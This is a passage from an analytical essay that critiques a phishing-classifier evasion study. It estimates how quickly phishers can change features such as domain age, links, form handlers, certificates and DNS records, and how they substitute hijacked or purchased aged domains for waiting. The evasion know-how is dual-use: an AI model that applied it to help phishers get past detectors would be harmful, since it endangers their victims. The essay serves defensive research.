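The average attack lasts 21.2 hours, so at least about 71% of attacks must end within 72 hours. If more than about 29% lasted longer, those attacks alone would push the average above 21.2 hours. This is Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that can't be negative. The true share ending within 72 hours may be higher, but the average alone doesn't establish that it is 95%.

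For campaigns grouped by domain, the 72-hour figure is close to impossible. Suppose that 95% of them ended within three days and that the other 5% lasted L days on average. To reach the overall average of 13.55 days, L would have to satisfy

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × L ≥ 13.55

which gives L ≥ 214 days. One domain in 20 would have had to stay active for an average of seven months, in a study that covered twelve. Among the 20 campaigns with the most visits, only one lasted that long.

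Allagan and colleagues also write that Bijmans and colleagues corroborate the timeline. The median of 24 hours supports the idea that a typical site is gone in about a day, but 75 of the 1,363 Dutch domains (5.5%) were up for more than a week. Fewer than 95% were therefore gone after seven days, let alone three.

The phishing study's reference list names the wrong authors for both papers, so these citations probably needed another check. The mistake has little effect on the median MEC of 2, which depends on surface edits having low costs. It matters more for the strict schedule, whose infinite costs assume a short attack window.

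### Averages, medians and victims

Correct figures would still leave a choice of deadline. Suppose there are ten attacks. Nine last 10 hours each and share 10% of the victims between them. The tenth lasts 20 days, or 480 hours, and gets the other 90%. If attack i lasts Dᵢ hours and has vᵢ victims, there are two ways to take an average of the n attacks:

Ordinary average = (D₁ + … + Dₙ) / n

Victim-weighted average = (v₁D₁ + … + vₙDₙ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ)

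| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Middle of the ten lengths | 10 hours |
| Ordinary average | (9 × 10 + 480) / 10 | 57 hours |
| Victim-weighted average | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 480 | 433 hours, or 18 days |

Each row describes the same attacks but gives the attacker a different deadline. The median is too short for even a one-day edit. The ordinary average leaves time for a one-day edit but not a two-week one, and the victim-weighted average leaves time for both.

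Real phishing is about as lopsided as this example. In the data of Oest and colleagues, the top 10% of attacks accounted for 89.13% of visits by known customers, and the top 5% accounted for 77.79%. They list the length and number of visits for each of the 20 largest campaigns, which together received almost a quarter of these visits. Only 10% of the visits to these 20 went to campaigns that lasted three days or less, while more than half went to campaigns that lasted at least 27 days. Smaller campaigns may well be shorter, so these shares may not apply to phishing as a whole.

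The median is the better guide to a typical phishing site, but it can be badly misleading for a defender who wants to reduce the number of victims, because most victims may visit sites that are far from typical.

However, once a classifier has caught a new site, the attacker may not have long to change it. Campaigns often last because they avoid detection. All the sophisticated sites that Oest and colleagues examined used cloaking, which means showing a harmless page or an error message to visitors that look like security software. A phisher whose site is blocked on the first day won't have 27 days to improve its reputation. The long campaigns show that attackers can sometimes finish slow edits after launch, but an attacker who needs a slow edit to get past the classifier would do better to start it before launch.

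### Preparation before launch

The attack window limits only what an attacker does after launch. Let w be the waiting time of an edit, L the lead time (how long before launch the attacker starts it) and W the attack window. The edit takes effect before the attack ends if

w < L + W

If w is no greater than L, the edit is ready for the first victim, however short the window is. The argument that infrastructure edits take too long assumes that L is close to zero.

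Suppose a classifier treats domains as trustworthy once they are at least 180 days old. A phisher with a three-day window can't meet that threshold by registering a domain on launch day, but can by registering it 180 days earlier, even if the site then stays up for only an hour. The domain doesn't need to host a phishing page while it ages, so there is little reason for anyone to blocklist it.

Waiting times can also overlap. A phisher could register one domain every day and leave each one unused for 180 days. After the first 180 days, an aged domain would become available every day, with about 180 more waiting. The first attack would happen 180 days later, but the number of attacks per month after that would not fall.

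Phishers normally make surface edits, such as setting up the links and the form, before sending anyone to the page. Oest and colleagues saw what looked like attackers testing their sites about an hour before the first victim arrived. If every edit had to fit inside the window, a surface edit that takes a full day would be too slow for most of the domains in *INFERMAL*. It is inconsistent to assume that attackers can prepare the page in advance but not the domain.

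Most of the Dutch phishers prepared very little. Bijmans and colleagues could reconstruct the full timeline for 818 domains, which typically came online about three hours after registration. The phishers behind one fake government login site sent out their text messages six hours after registering the domain, and the site was offline 12 hours later. But 114 of the 818 domains, or 14%, were registered more than a day before they came online, some of them many days before. The timing alone doesn't show that these phishers were ageing the domains on purpose, since they may have had other reasons to wait.

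A larger study found longer gaps between registration and detection. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) collected 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months and found registration dates for about three quarters of them. For domains that attackers seemed to have registered themselves, the median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days and the average was 206 days. The median was 1.4 days for sites imitating the US Postal Service and 440 days for those imitating Microsoft.

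These gaps don't directly measure preparation time. A domain detected after 200 days may have been unused for 199 of them, or it may have hosted an unreported phishing page all along. The sorting method adds some uncertainty too, because Lim and colleagues identified attackers' own domains partly by features of their names, such as a brand or a random-looking string. Even so, many phishing domains are weeks or months old by the time anyone lists them. A detector that checks such a domain will measure its full age, whatever the attacker was doing in the meantime.

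A phisher who registers a domain months ahead has to choose its name before knowing which company or news story will make the best lure. A domain named after a bank may also attract attention while it sits unused. But 770 of the 1,363 Dutch domains used general words such as "payment" or "verification" instead of a bank's name, and names like these would be easier to keep in reserve. An attacker who hijacks an established website gets an old domain without waiting.

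The infinite costs in the strict schedule therefore fit a phisher who starts with a new domain on launch day. A phisher with a stock of aged domains can raise domain age to +1 in minutes by choosing a different domain from the stock. A site that the strict schedule counts as unable to evade the classifier could then evade it, if domain age was the only obstacle.

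## How long each website feature takes to change

Allagan and colleagues group features by what they describe, such as the look of the page or the standing of the domain, but the time an edit takes depends on the exact rule that assigns a website −1, 0 or +1. For example, two detectors can both use "domain age" but calculate it so differently that a new domain needs six months to pass one and can pass the other immediately.

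The time needed to change a feature includes the attacker's own work, any wait for another organization to act, and any delay before the detector's data source reflects the change. Changing a link takes only the attacker's own work. Getting a site into a search engine also requires waiting for the search engine to crawl it. A popularity ranking may take days to reflect a rise in visitors.

### One feature name, several rules

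Mohammad and McCluskey's listing of the phishing study's dataset names the features, but the coding rules are in a separate document. Mohammad, Thabtah and McCluskey (2015) explain in *Phishing Websites Dataset* that they collected the data with their own software, following rules from a 2012 article. *Predicting phishing websites based on self-structuring neural network* (Mohammad, Thabtah and McCluskey, 2014) gives rules for 17 features and applies them to 1,400 websites. *Applying Business Analytics in Practice* (Al-Mahrouqi, 2016), a master's dissertation on the larger dataset, describes all 30 features, often without exact thresholds.

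These descriptions don't always agree, and later papers add more versions. For domain age, the 2014 rules require more than two years for +1 and give 0 to domains between one and two years old. *Detecting Phishing sites Without Visiting them* (2022) requires 12 months, and *Using network structure and community detection to discover important website features* (2022) requires six. *PhishNet* (2024) also requires 12 months, but defines age as the time between a domain's creation and its expiry.

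| What counts as a legitimate domain | Wait for a domain registered today |
|---|---|
| More than 2 years old | 2 years |
| At least 12 months old | 1 year |
| More than 6 months old | 6 months |
| At least 12 months from creation to expiry | None |

The wait in the last row is zero because every new .com domain is registered for at least a year, so it would pass on its first day.

Domain age takes only two values in the phishing study's data, so the data can't be based on the 2014 version. The six-month version is the most likely source, since Al-Mahrouqi also gives six months as the low end of a legitimate site's life.

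Copying rules from one paper to another is also risky. *PhishNet* explains that legitimate domains are older, but then gives a rule that marks domains older than 12 months as phishing. A cost schedule based on that rule would wrongly assume that the attacker wants a younger domain.

Even with an agreed rule, the coded value hides how far a domain is from the threshold. If a domain is a days old and the rule requires T days, the remaining wait is

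w = max(0, T − a)

If the threshold T is 183 days, a domain registered today will reach it in 183 days, and one that is 181 days old will reach it in two. Both have the value −1, and the phishing study's base schedule assigns 8 units to raising either of them to +1. Only the older domain can reach the threshold during a three-day attack.

### Links and the login form

The feature URL_of_Anchor measures where a page's clickable links (HTML "anchors") lead. In the 2014 rules, a page gets +1 if fewer than 20% of its links lead to another domain, 0 if 20% to 50% do, and −1 if more than 50% do.

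Suppose the fake bank's page has 40 links, and 36 of them lead to the real bank. That is 90%, so the value is −1. The phisher can redirect 16 links to the fake site's own domain, which leaves 20 of 40 leading elsewhere and raises the value to 0. Redirecting 29 leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5%, and raises it to +1. The phisher could instead keep all 36 and add new links that lead to the fake site, 32 to reach 0 or 141 to reach +1.

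A short script can make any of these changes in seconds, so the schedule's estimate of "hours to days" is, if anything, too long. The schedule sets the cost of reaching +1 at twice the cost of reaching 0, but redirecting 13 more links takes almost no extra time.

The replacement links may have to lead somewhere. *NoPhish* (2024), which describes a browser extension for detecting phishing, has a version of this feature that also looks for links that don't lead to any webpage. The phisher can satisfy that rule by pointing every link at the fake login page. The page may then be less convincing to a victim who clicks on "Privacy policy", but an estimate based on time doesn't include that drawback.

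The exact threshold matters much less for outside links than for domain age. If a detector's developer lowers the limit on outside links from 20% to 10%, the phisher only needs a few more seconds to change the extra links, whereas raising the minimum domain age from six months to twelve makes the phisher wait another six months.

SFH, or server form handler, is the address where a form sends what the victim types. The 2014 rules give −1 if that address is empty, 0 if it belongs to a different domain, and +1 if it belongs to the page's own domain. Browsers send a form with an empty address back to the page itself, so a phisher can move from −1 to +1 by typing the page's own address into the form, without changing anything else about the page. To move from 0 to +1, the phisher needs a small program on the fake site to receive the passwords and pass them on. A phisher who already has one can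 install it within minutes.

### Certificates and their age

Allagan and colleagues treat the certificate feature, SSLfinal_State, as a surface feature because a phisher can get a free certificate within a day from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues them automatically. They are right about how long this takes. According to *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*, certificate authorities issue a certificate after verifying who controls the domain. Software can complete that check in minutes. Among the Dutch phishing sites that Bijmans and colleagues found through logs of new certificates, the typical site was online about three hours after its domain was registered.

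But a certificate may not be enough for +1. Under the 2014 rules, a site gets −1 if it lacks HTTPS (the encrypted connection that a certificate makes possible), 0 if its certificate comes from an untrusted issuer, and +1 if it comes from a trusted one, such as GeoTrust, GoDaddy, Network Solutions, Thawte or VeriSign. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, nine months after the dataset appeared, so the original list couldn't have included it. Under a fixed list like that one, a free certificate from Let's Encrypt would only get a site to 0.

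Other versions of the rule also require a minimum certificate age. Al-Mahrouqi, citing the dataset's creators, writes that a well-trusted certificate is usually at least two years old. *Detecting Phishing sites Without Visiting them* requires a trusted issuer and a certificate at least one year old.

A certificate's "age" could mean the time since the authority issued it or the period for which it is valid. In 2015, authorities sold certificates valid for several years, so a phisher could have met a requirement for a long validity period on the day of purchase, but would have had to wait a year or more to meet a requirement for time since issue.

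Neither reading works today. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates last 90 days. Since March 2026, browser makers and certificate authorities have limited all new public certificates to 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029.

| Requirement for +1, besides a trusted issuer | Time needed in 2015 | Time needed with a new certificate in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hours to days | Minutes to hours |
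| Valid for at least a year in total | Hours to days | Impossible |
| Issued at least a year ago | A year | Impossible |

Legitimate sites must renew their certificates just as often, so a detector that applied either age requirement to new certificates would penalize almost every site. A modern detector has to drop the requirement, and without it the one-day estimate is reasonable. For the 2015 data, it is uncertain whether a phisher could have raised this feature to +1 in a day.

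The age requirement has another odd effect. A new certificate from a trusted issuer is too young for +1, and the middle category is only for untrusted issuers. If everything else counts as phishing, the site would get a better value by using a certificate from an untrusted issuer.

The data values also seem inconsistent with how phishers behaved at the time. According to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, fewer than 2% of phishing sites used HTTPS in 2015, compared with 74% in 2019. But in the experiment by Allagan and colleagues, the sites that could not evade the tree-based models all had the certificate feature at +1, and they made up 17% to 19% of the sample. The share with a good certificate could be higher, because some of those sites may have evaded the models in other ways.

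Perhaps many of these phishing pages were on hijacked websites that already had certificates. Or the collection software may have checked only whether the domain had a certificate, not whether the phishing page used it. Which explanation is right matters because so many of the lowest-cost evasions involve certificates. Allagan and colleagues tested a higher cost for this edit, but they didn't test the possibility that a phisher can't change the certificate feature to +1 at all.

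### DNS records and length of registration

The schedule's clearest mistake is the time it gives for changing the DNS record. Under the 2014 rules, a site gets −1 if its DNS record is empty or missing and +1 otherwise. Allagan and colleagues put this feature in the infrastructure group, which they say takes weeks to months to change, and give "DNS propagation" as an example of a change that takes several weeks.

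DNS propagation is the delay while computers around the internet replace their stored copies of an old record. It usually takes minutes or hours, and rarely more than two days. Phishers' use of new domains also shows that DNS records don't take weeks to start working. The Dutch phishing sites that were online three hours after registration must have had working DNS records by then. In a small experiment by DNSRF, a research group that studies the domain name system, 63% of phishing domains were less than four days old. DNSRF also cites a larger 2022 study by Interisle, a consulting firm, in which phishers had used 41% of the reported domains within 14 days of registration.

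A phishing site with its own domain name can hardly operate without a DNS record, because browsers use the record to find the server. A value of −1 for this feature is therefore strange on a working site. Some phishing links use a numerical address instead of a domain name, and those sites may have no record. Other sites may have lost their records before the software checked them. Mohammad and colleagues note that deleted domains have no DNS record, and many phishing sites disappear within a day. For those sites, a detector that checked while they were active would have found a record.

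Some descriptions of the feature refer to WHOIS, a public database of domain registrations. Al-Mahrouqi describes phishing sites as those with empty or missing WHOIS records. Changing that version of the feature doesn't take weeks either, because the registrar creates the record when someone registers the domain. Whichever version the data use, the strict schedule assigns an infinite cost to a change that a phisher can make in an afternoon.

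The length of a domain's registration is also quicker to change than assumed in the schedule. Al-Mahrouqi describes phishing domains as registered for less than a year, if at all, and legitimate ones for at least two years. *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* (2020) includes the same feature on the grounds that legitimate owners often pay for several years in advance.

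A phisher can do that too. Registrars sell .com domains for up to ten years, and the owner of an existing domain can usually extend its registration at any time. The new expiry date normally appears in the registration record within minutes or hours. Allagan and colleagues estimate that this change takes days to weeks and assign it a cost of 6 units. In practice, the phisher needs only a few clicks and the money for the extra years. Waiting doesn't lower the price, though the price may deter a phisher who expects to lose the domain the next day.

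Some detectors measure the time left until the registration expires instead of its total length. *Detecting Phishing sites Without Visiting them*, for example, treats less than six months left as a sign of phishing. By this measure, a domain looks more suspicious as it gets older. Suppose a phisher registers a domain for one year and leaves it unused for 200 days to pass a six-month age test. Only 165 days then remain, so the domain fails the expiration test. Renewing the registration fixes this immediately, but the example shows that one edit can undo another, contrary to the phishing study's assumption.

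### Getting into Google

Google_Index is +1 if the site appears in Google's search results and −1 otherwise. *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* points out that phishing pages have little need to appear in search results, since victims usually reach them through links in emails.

The schedule assigns days to weeks for getting a page listed on Google, one of the few assigned times that look about right. Google tells website owners that it can take from a few days to a few weeks to visit a page after they ask it to, and it does not promise to list every page it visits. A phisher can submit a page in minutes but has no control over how long Google takes after that, so most of the time is spent waiting.

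If the detector checks only whether Google lists the domain, the phisher can put up a harmless page, wait for Google to list it, and add the fake login page later. If it checks for the exact page, the phisher has to let Google's software visit that address, which risks detection because Google also runs one of the main blocklists. Cloaking, which shows Google a harmless version of the page, would reduce that risk.

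### Rankings that no longer exist

The feature web_traffic is based on rankings from Alexa, a company that ranked websites by popularity. The 2014 rules give +1 to sites in Alexa's top 100,000, 0 to sites with a lower rank, and −1 to sites that Alexa did not list. Attracting enough real visitors to enter the top 100,000 could easily take months, which matches the schedule's assumption.

But an attacker only has to change the ranking, which may not require real visitors. In 2019 Victor Le Pochat and colleagues, who built a harder-to-manipulate ranking called Tranco, reported that a single web request could alter a site's rank on Alexa. If one faked visit could get an unlisted site onto the list, it would have raised this feature from −1 to 0 almost immediately. Reaching the top 100,000 would have taken more faked visits, but not necessarily much more time.

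This result may not apply to the phishing study's data, because Mohammad and colleagues collected it before Alexa's list became much more changeable in early 2018, and manipulation may have worked more slowly before then. The months in the schedule are therefore plausible for honest growth in 2015, but probably far too long for manipulation a few years later.

Amazon, which owned Alexa, closed the service in 2022. Two years later, *PhishNet* still described a rule based on Alexa's top 100,000. A detector that uses a closed ranking will find no record for any site, so the feature can't help it distinguish phishing sites from legitimate ones. If the developer switches to Tranco, the time an attacker needs to change the feature also changes. Tranco's standard list combines several rankings over 30 days, so one day of fake traffic has much less effect than a month of it.

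PageRank has a similar problem. *Using network structure and community detection to discover important website features* counts a site as legitimate if its PageRank is above 0.2, and reports that 95% of the phishing sites in the data had no PageRank.

Some phishing sites may have had no chance of getting a public PageRank score. Google last updated these scores in December 2013 and removed them in 2016, so a domain registered in 2014 could have collected links for a year without ever receiving one. Waiting longer would not have helped the phisher change this feature, and the missing score showed only that the site was new. The exact dates when Mohammad and colleagues collected each site would show how often this happened.

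*Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* uses Open PageRank as a substitute for Google's PageRank. Estimating the cost of changing that feature requires knowing how long Open PageRank takes to register new links, because Google's old timetable no longer applies.

### Middle values that no rule produces

The phishing study's schedule gives a cost for three upward edits to each of the 30 features, or 90 edits in all: −1 to 0, −1 to +1, and 0 to +1. Only 46 of these are possible in the dataset, because eight features have three values and allow three upward edits each, while the other 22 have two values and allow one each. The remaining 44 edits start or end at a value that the feature never has in the data.

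Al-Mahrouqi and *High Accuracy Phishing Detection Based on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) both list the values these features can take. Links, form address, certificate and traffic can be −1, 0 or +1. Registration length, Google listing, DNS record, domain age and PageRank can only be −1 or +1.

These five features have no middle value, so there is no time to estimate for moving one to 0. A domain has either passed the six-month threshold or not, and a site either appears in Google or does not. Domain age did have a middle value in the 2014 rules, for domains one to two years old. A new domain would have needed a year to reach it, but the base schedule assigns that change the same 4 units as moving the DNS record feature to a middle value that doesn't exist.

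For the fake bank in the first section, the certificate is at 0, the links and domain age are at −1, and the MEC is 3, which is the cost of fixing the links and the certificate. If the certificate rule is corrected so that an age requirement keeps the certificate from reaching +1, the lowest-cost evasion is to raise the links and the domain age to 0, for a total of 5. If the domain age rule is also corrected so that 0 isn't possible, the phisher has to raise domain age to +1, which costs 8 and takes six months, too long for a new site to complete during an ordinary attack.

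The strict schedule would also change. It allows an infrastructure feature to move only from −1 to 0, so a version consistent with the data would allow no edits to the DNS record, domain age or PageRank.

The direction of an edit also needs checking. The feature that counts how often a site redirects visitors takes only the values 0 and +1 in both lists. In the 2014 rules, +1 meant fewer than two redirects and −1 meant more than four, so either the rule or the coding must have changed. If 0 now means few redirects and +1 means many, an attacker who always moves features towards +1 would make the site look more suspicious.

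### Quick edits against other detectors

A quick edit may not help the attacker. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested how well low-cost attacks work against phishing detectors. They built 18 detectors with different data, algorithms and features, and tried 12 attacks on each.

Apruzzese and colleagues classify attacks by where the attacker makes the change. A phisher can always change the website. Someone with access to the detector's software could also change the measurements during processing, or change the finished feature values. An attacker inside the detector could set the domain age feature to +1 within seconds, without owning an old domain, but would first have to break in. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unlikely that a phisher would invest many resources just to evade a detector, since the victim still has to fall for the page. Their most realistic attacks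 therefore involve changes to the website that take few resources.

These realistic attacks reduced the detectors' performance by 3% to 10%. The reductions were statistically significant, but a good detector would still catch most phishing sites. Some detectors seemed unaffected by the most realistic attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues call these detectors immune, based on a p-value of 0.22, which means that if the attacks had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large 22% of the time. The test found no clear harm, but it didn't show that there was none.

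The phishing study's results look far worse for the defender. With a budget of 2 units, its attacker could get about three quarters of caught sites past the classifier. Part of the difference arises because the study's exact search finds the best edits for each site, while a typical phisher has to guess.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because limiting the attacker to 50 tests made little difference in the phishing study. The detectors probably matter too, because a model that relies heavily on links and certificates will fail when those change, while one that uses many other signals may not. The phishing study also changes coded feature values without building the altered pages, so some of its evasions may not work on real websites.

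Quick page edits are therefore a real threat, but their speed alone doesn't show how many sites they will get past a particular detector.

### Assigned and actual times

The table compares the times the phishing study assigned with the evidence for each feature. The actual times are for a phisher who starts with a new domain and wants to reach +1. Buying or hijacking an older domain can shorten some of these times. The confidence column covers both the rule and the time, so an uncertain rule lowers confidence even where the time is well known.

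| Feature | Rule for +1 | Assigned time | Actual time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links (URL_of_Anchor) | Few links lead to other domains; under 20% in the 2014 rules | Hours to days | Minutes | High |
| Form address (SFH) | Form sends data to the page's own domain | Hours to days | Minutes | High |
| Certificate (SSLfinal_State) | Trusted issuer, possibly with a minimum age of one or two years | Hours to days | Minutes to hours without an age requirement; impossible with one under current limits | High for getting a certificate, low for reaching +1 in the 2015 data |
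| Registration length (Domain_registration_length) | Registered for about two years or more | Days to weeks | Minutes to hours, plus the price of extra years | High |
| Google listing (Google_Index) | Site appears in Google | Days to weeks | Days to weeks, with no guarantee | Medium |
| DNS record (DNSRecord) | Record exists in DNS or WHOIS | Weeks to months | Minutes to hours, occasionally two days | High |
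| Domain age (age_of_domain) | Probably at least six months | Weeks to months | Six months, less the domain's current age | High for the wait, medium for the threshold |
| Traffic (web_traffic) | In Alexa's top 100,000 | Weeks to months | Probably months for honest growth and possibly days for manipulation; impossible since Alexa closed | Low |
| PageRank (Page_Rank) | Score above 0.2 | Weeks to months | Months at best before 2014; impossible for newer domains | Medium |

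## Replacing time with money, theft or automation

Under the time-to-effect principle, a slow change is costly because the attacker has to wait for it. This doesn't hold when someone else has already done the waiting. For example, a phisher who breaks into a website that a dentist registered eight years ago gets an eight-year-old domain the same day.

### Hijacked domains and new ones

Moura, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Phishing Attacks at ccTLD Scale*, measured how often this happens. They worked with the registries for .nl (the Netherlands), .be (Belgium) and .ie (Ireland), so they had exact registration dates. They matched these records with a commercial blocklist and found 28,754 phishing domains over a period of up to ten years.

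Phishers who imitated international companies mostly used old domains, which Moura and colleagues believe were hijacked, while those who imitated local companies mostly registered new ones.

| Domain ending | Median age when imitating American companies | Median age when imitating local companies |
|---|---|---|
| .nl | 1,752 days (4.8 years) | 2.5 days |
| .be | 1,923 days (5.3 years) | 2 days |

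Old domains made up about 80% of the total, and 75% for .nl alone. A phisher pays no registration fee for a hijacked domain.

Moura and colleagues inferred the 80% from the domains' ages. They counted a domain as the attacker's own if it was less than seven days old when the blocklist reported it, and treated older ones as probably hijacked. A phisher who registered a domain and left it unused for a year would therefore count as a hijacker. Few of the .nl and .be domains were between a week and three months old, so short waits can't explain much of the 80%, but long ones could. One registrar also deleted 27% of the older .nl domains under its own abuse policy, and Moura and colleagues accept that these may have belonged to attackers. If attackers had registered all of them, the hijacked share for .nl would fall from 75% to about 55%.

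Many criminals buy new domains. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) counts nearly 85 million new domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com, of which 8.5 million were on blocklists for malicious activity by mid-May 2026. Interisle's figures don't contradict the Dutch ones, because they measure how many new domains turn out to be malicious rather than how many phishing attacks use new domains.

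The big advantage of a new domain is that the phisher chooses the name. Moura and colleagues point out that a barbecue restaurant's address is unconvincing for a site posing as a bank. The new .nl domains often contained Dutch words, which suggests the attackers knew Dutch. Only people and businesses with a connection to Ireland can register .ie domains, and this rule nearly eliminated phishing on new .ie domains but did not stop attackers from hijacking existing ones. To get around the rule, some attackers used forged identity documents to register 120 .ie domains on a Friday, but reports of abuse arrived over the weekend and the domains soon stopped working.

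### What a hijacked domain does to the cost schedule

A phisher who registers a lookalike of a Dutch bank's domain has to wait until it is old enough to pass the rule, probably six months, but one who hijacks an old website doesn't have to wait because the domain-age feature is already at +1. The median age of all the .nl phishing domains was 1,641 days, so more than half of them would pass even the strictest version of the rule, which requires two years.

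The fake bank from the first section scored −4 on its week-old domain. On a hijacked domain old enough for an age value of +1, the same page scores −1 + 0 + 3 = +2, and the classifier accepts it without any edits. The search for the MEC starts from a site the classifier has already caught, but this phisher started with one it accepts, so neither the base schedule's cost of 8 units nor the strict schedule's infinite cost applies.

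An old website may also have visitors, links from other sites and a Google listing. The base schedule counts the cost of each separately. Raising domain age, traffic and PageRank from −1 to +1 costs 8 units each, and the Google listing costs 6, for a total of 30. That is over the 18 units at which Allagan and colleagues stop searching, yet an attacker could make all four changes by breaking into a single site. To represent hijacking, a schedule needs an edit that changes several features together and costs less than the separate changes combined.

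Hijacking still takes some labour time. The phisher has to find a website with a security hole or pay someone who has access to one, and Moura and colleagues don't measure how much time or money this takes. An old domain also didn't keep a phishing page up for long once the blocklist reported it. About 80% of the .nl attacks were over within 24 hours of the report, and pages on old and new domains came down at similar speeds.

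### Buying a domain that has already aged

A phisher can also buy an old domain legally. The network security company Infoblox estimates in *Drop Something?* (2026) that buyers re-register about 65,000 expired domains every day, roughly a fifth of all new registrations.

An expired domain normally keeps its original creation date if a registrar auctions it before the registry deletes it. If the registry deletes it first, the next owner gets a new date, and a detector that reads the creation date would treat the domain as new, even though other websites may still link to it. A buyer who needs an old creation date therefore has to buy before deletion, while one who only wants the old links and visitors can buy before or after.

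Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) describes a group it calls Sable Squirrel, which buys expired domains in bulk and runs illegal sports streams that lead viewers to gambling sites. Infoblox found prices for about 160 of the group's expired domains, totaling more than $430,000, or about $2,700 each. It extrapolated to the group's other expired domains to get the $7 million in the title. That estimate could be too high if expensive purchases leave more public records than cheap ones.

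Half of the domains were in use within about five days of purchase, and 24% on the same day. Most of the purchases went through GoDaddy, a registrar that auctions expiring domains, so many of the domains probably kept their creation dates.

| How to get a domain more than six months old | Wait | Price | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register a .com domain and leave it unused | Six months | About $10 a year | The phisher must choose the name long before the attack |
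| Buy an expired domain before deletion | Days | About $2,700 on average for Sable Squirrel | The name must be one that is for sale |
| Buy an expired domain after deletion | Six months, if the detector reads the creation date | Varies | The domain's age starts again at zero |
| Hijack someone else's website | However long the break-in takes | No registration fee | The owner chose the name and may remove the page |

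At $2,700, an aged domain costs about 260 times as much as a new one. A streaming site that earns money for months may justify that price, but most phishing pages are gone in about a day. Phishers also seem to care about much smaller sums. According to the Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, a registration price one dollar lower is associated with 6.6% more malicious domains. Price may not be the only cause, since cheap registrars may also attract criminals for other reasons, such as weak checks on customers. Even so, few phishers who shop around to save a dollar are likely to pay $2,700 for an aged domain.

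### What established accounts sell for

Detectors of fake social media accounts also use features that take time to build up, such as an account's age and its number of followers. Attackers can instead buy accounts that are already old and have many followers. For *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) collected 38,253 advertisements from 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, with large differences between platforms.

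| Platform | Median asking price, February to June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Facebook | $14 |
| X | $17 |
| Instagram | $298 |
| TikTok | $755 |
| YouTube | $759 |

New accounts cost far less. A University of Cambridge index tracks the price of verifying a fake account by text message, a step that many platforms require. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. The accounts for sale on X may also come with followers and a history of posts, so the gap between $0.26 and $17 can't be attributed to age alone.

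Asking prices can be much higher than what buyers pay. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 listings on Fameswap, one of the larger marketplaces, with a combined price of $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. The 1,590 sales with a published price came to $1.16 million, or about $730 each. A few absurd listings, including 16 priced above $1 million, inflate the first average, and the most expensive sales may happen in private. A cost schedule based on the average listing could still overstate the price of an established account by a factor of 20.

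Sellers also advertise accounts as a way past fraud checks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that offers "high trust" Google Ads accounts for between £5 and €300. In December 2024, DomainTools found more than 100 newly registered domains with sites that claimed to sell aged or verified accounts (*Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024*). Some of these shops may be scams, so an advertisement is weak evidence that a buyer would receive a working account.

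### Comparing the price with the profit

With costs in dollars, Kireev and colleagues can define the utility of an attack as the gain minus the cost:

u = g − c

The attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least τ, the smallest profit worth the trouble. Rearranging u ≥ τ gives

c ≤ g − τ

so the attacker's budget is different for every target. Suppose a fraudster needs a new payment card to get past a detector. Kireev and colleagues put the price at about $20, based on American darknet markets. If the fraudster wants a profit of at least $50, the card is worth buying for a $200 transaction, which leaves $180, but not for a $60 one, which leaves $40.

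This changes which defenses work. On their home-loan data, Kireev and colleagues trained some models against attackers with the same budget for every application. Those models gave little protection against an attacker who spent more on bigger loans, and a few increased that attacker's profit. Models trained with a budget based on each loan's size did better. Even a lenient version cut the attacker's success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

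The loan example also includes a way to buy something that normally takes years. In credit piggybacking, a person with a good credit history lets someone else share their credit account for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Getting from a score of x to a score of x′ then takes

n = log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

deals. A buyer with a score of 0.2 reaches 0.6 after one deal, 0.8 after two and 0.9 after three. If each deal costs C dollars, the whole change costs 3C, and the later deals buy less improvement for the same money. The phishing study's schedule has nothing like this, since it charges the same for the first step up as for the second.

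Most of the loan prices are guesses. Kireev and colleagues set the cost of a fake diploma or similar forgery at $1,000 "for the sake of an example". They also count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, so average profits are $400,000 to $600,000 and it hardly matters whether a forgery costs $100 or $1,000.

This model, like the earlier Twitter experiment by Kulynych and colleagues, has no price for account age, even though Kireev and colleagues list it among the features a bot operator could buy.

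### A $30.50 attack on crowd fact-checking

X, formerly Twitter, lets users attach fact-checking notes to misleading posts through a system called Community Notes. Other users rate each note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) worked out what it would cost to fake that agreement. Some of them work on Community Notes at X.

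In the attack, several accounts first rate old notes so that the accounts seem to belong to people with different politics. Then they all rate the target note, usually as helpful. In simulations on real data, fewer than 10 extra ratings moved as many as 10.7% of the lower-scoring half of notes over the display threshold. The simulations covered only the core scoring method, without X's other safeguards.

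Selvam and colleagues model the cost of manipulating one note as

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

Here c_m is the cost of training a model to predict how notes will score, which is close to zero. The attack needs n_v ratings, each rating takes n_a accounts, an account costs c_a to keep, and a rating costs c_v to cast. An account needs a phone number, and the cheapest plan is about $3 a month. A rating takes 10 seconds, or about 5 cents at California's minimum wage. For 10 ratings from 10 accounts,

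C = 0 + 10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50

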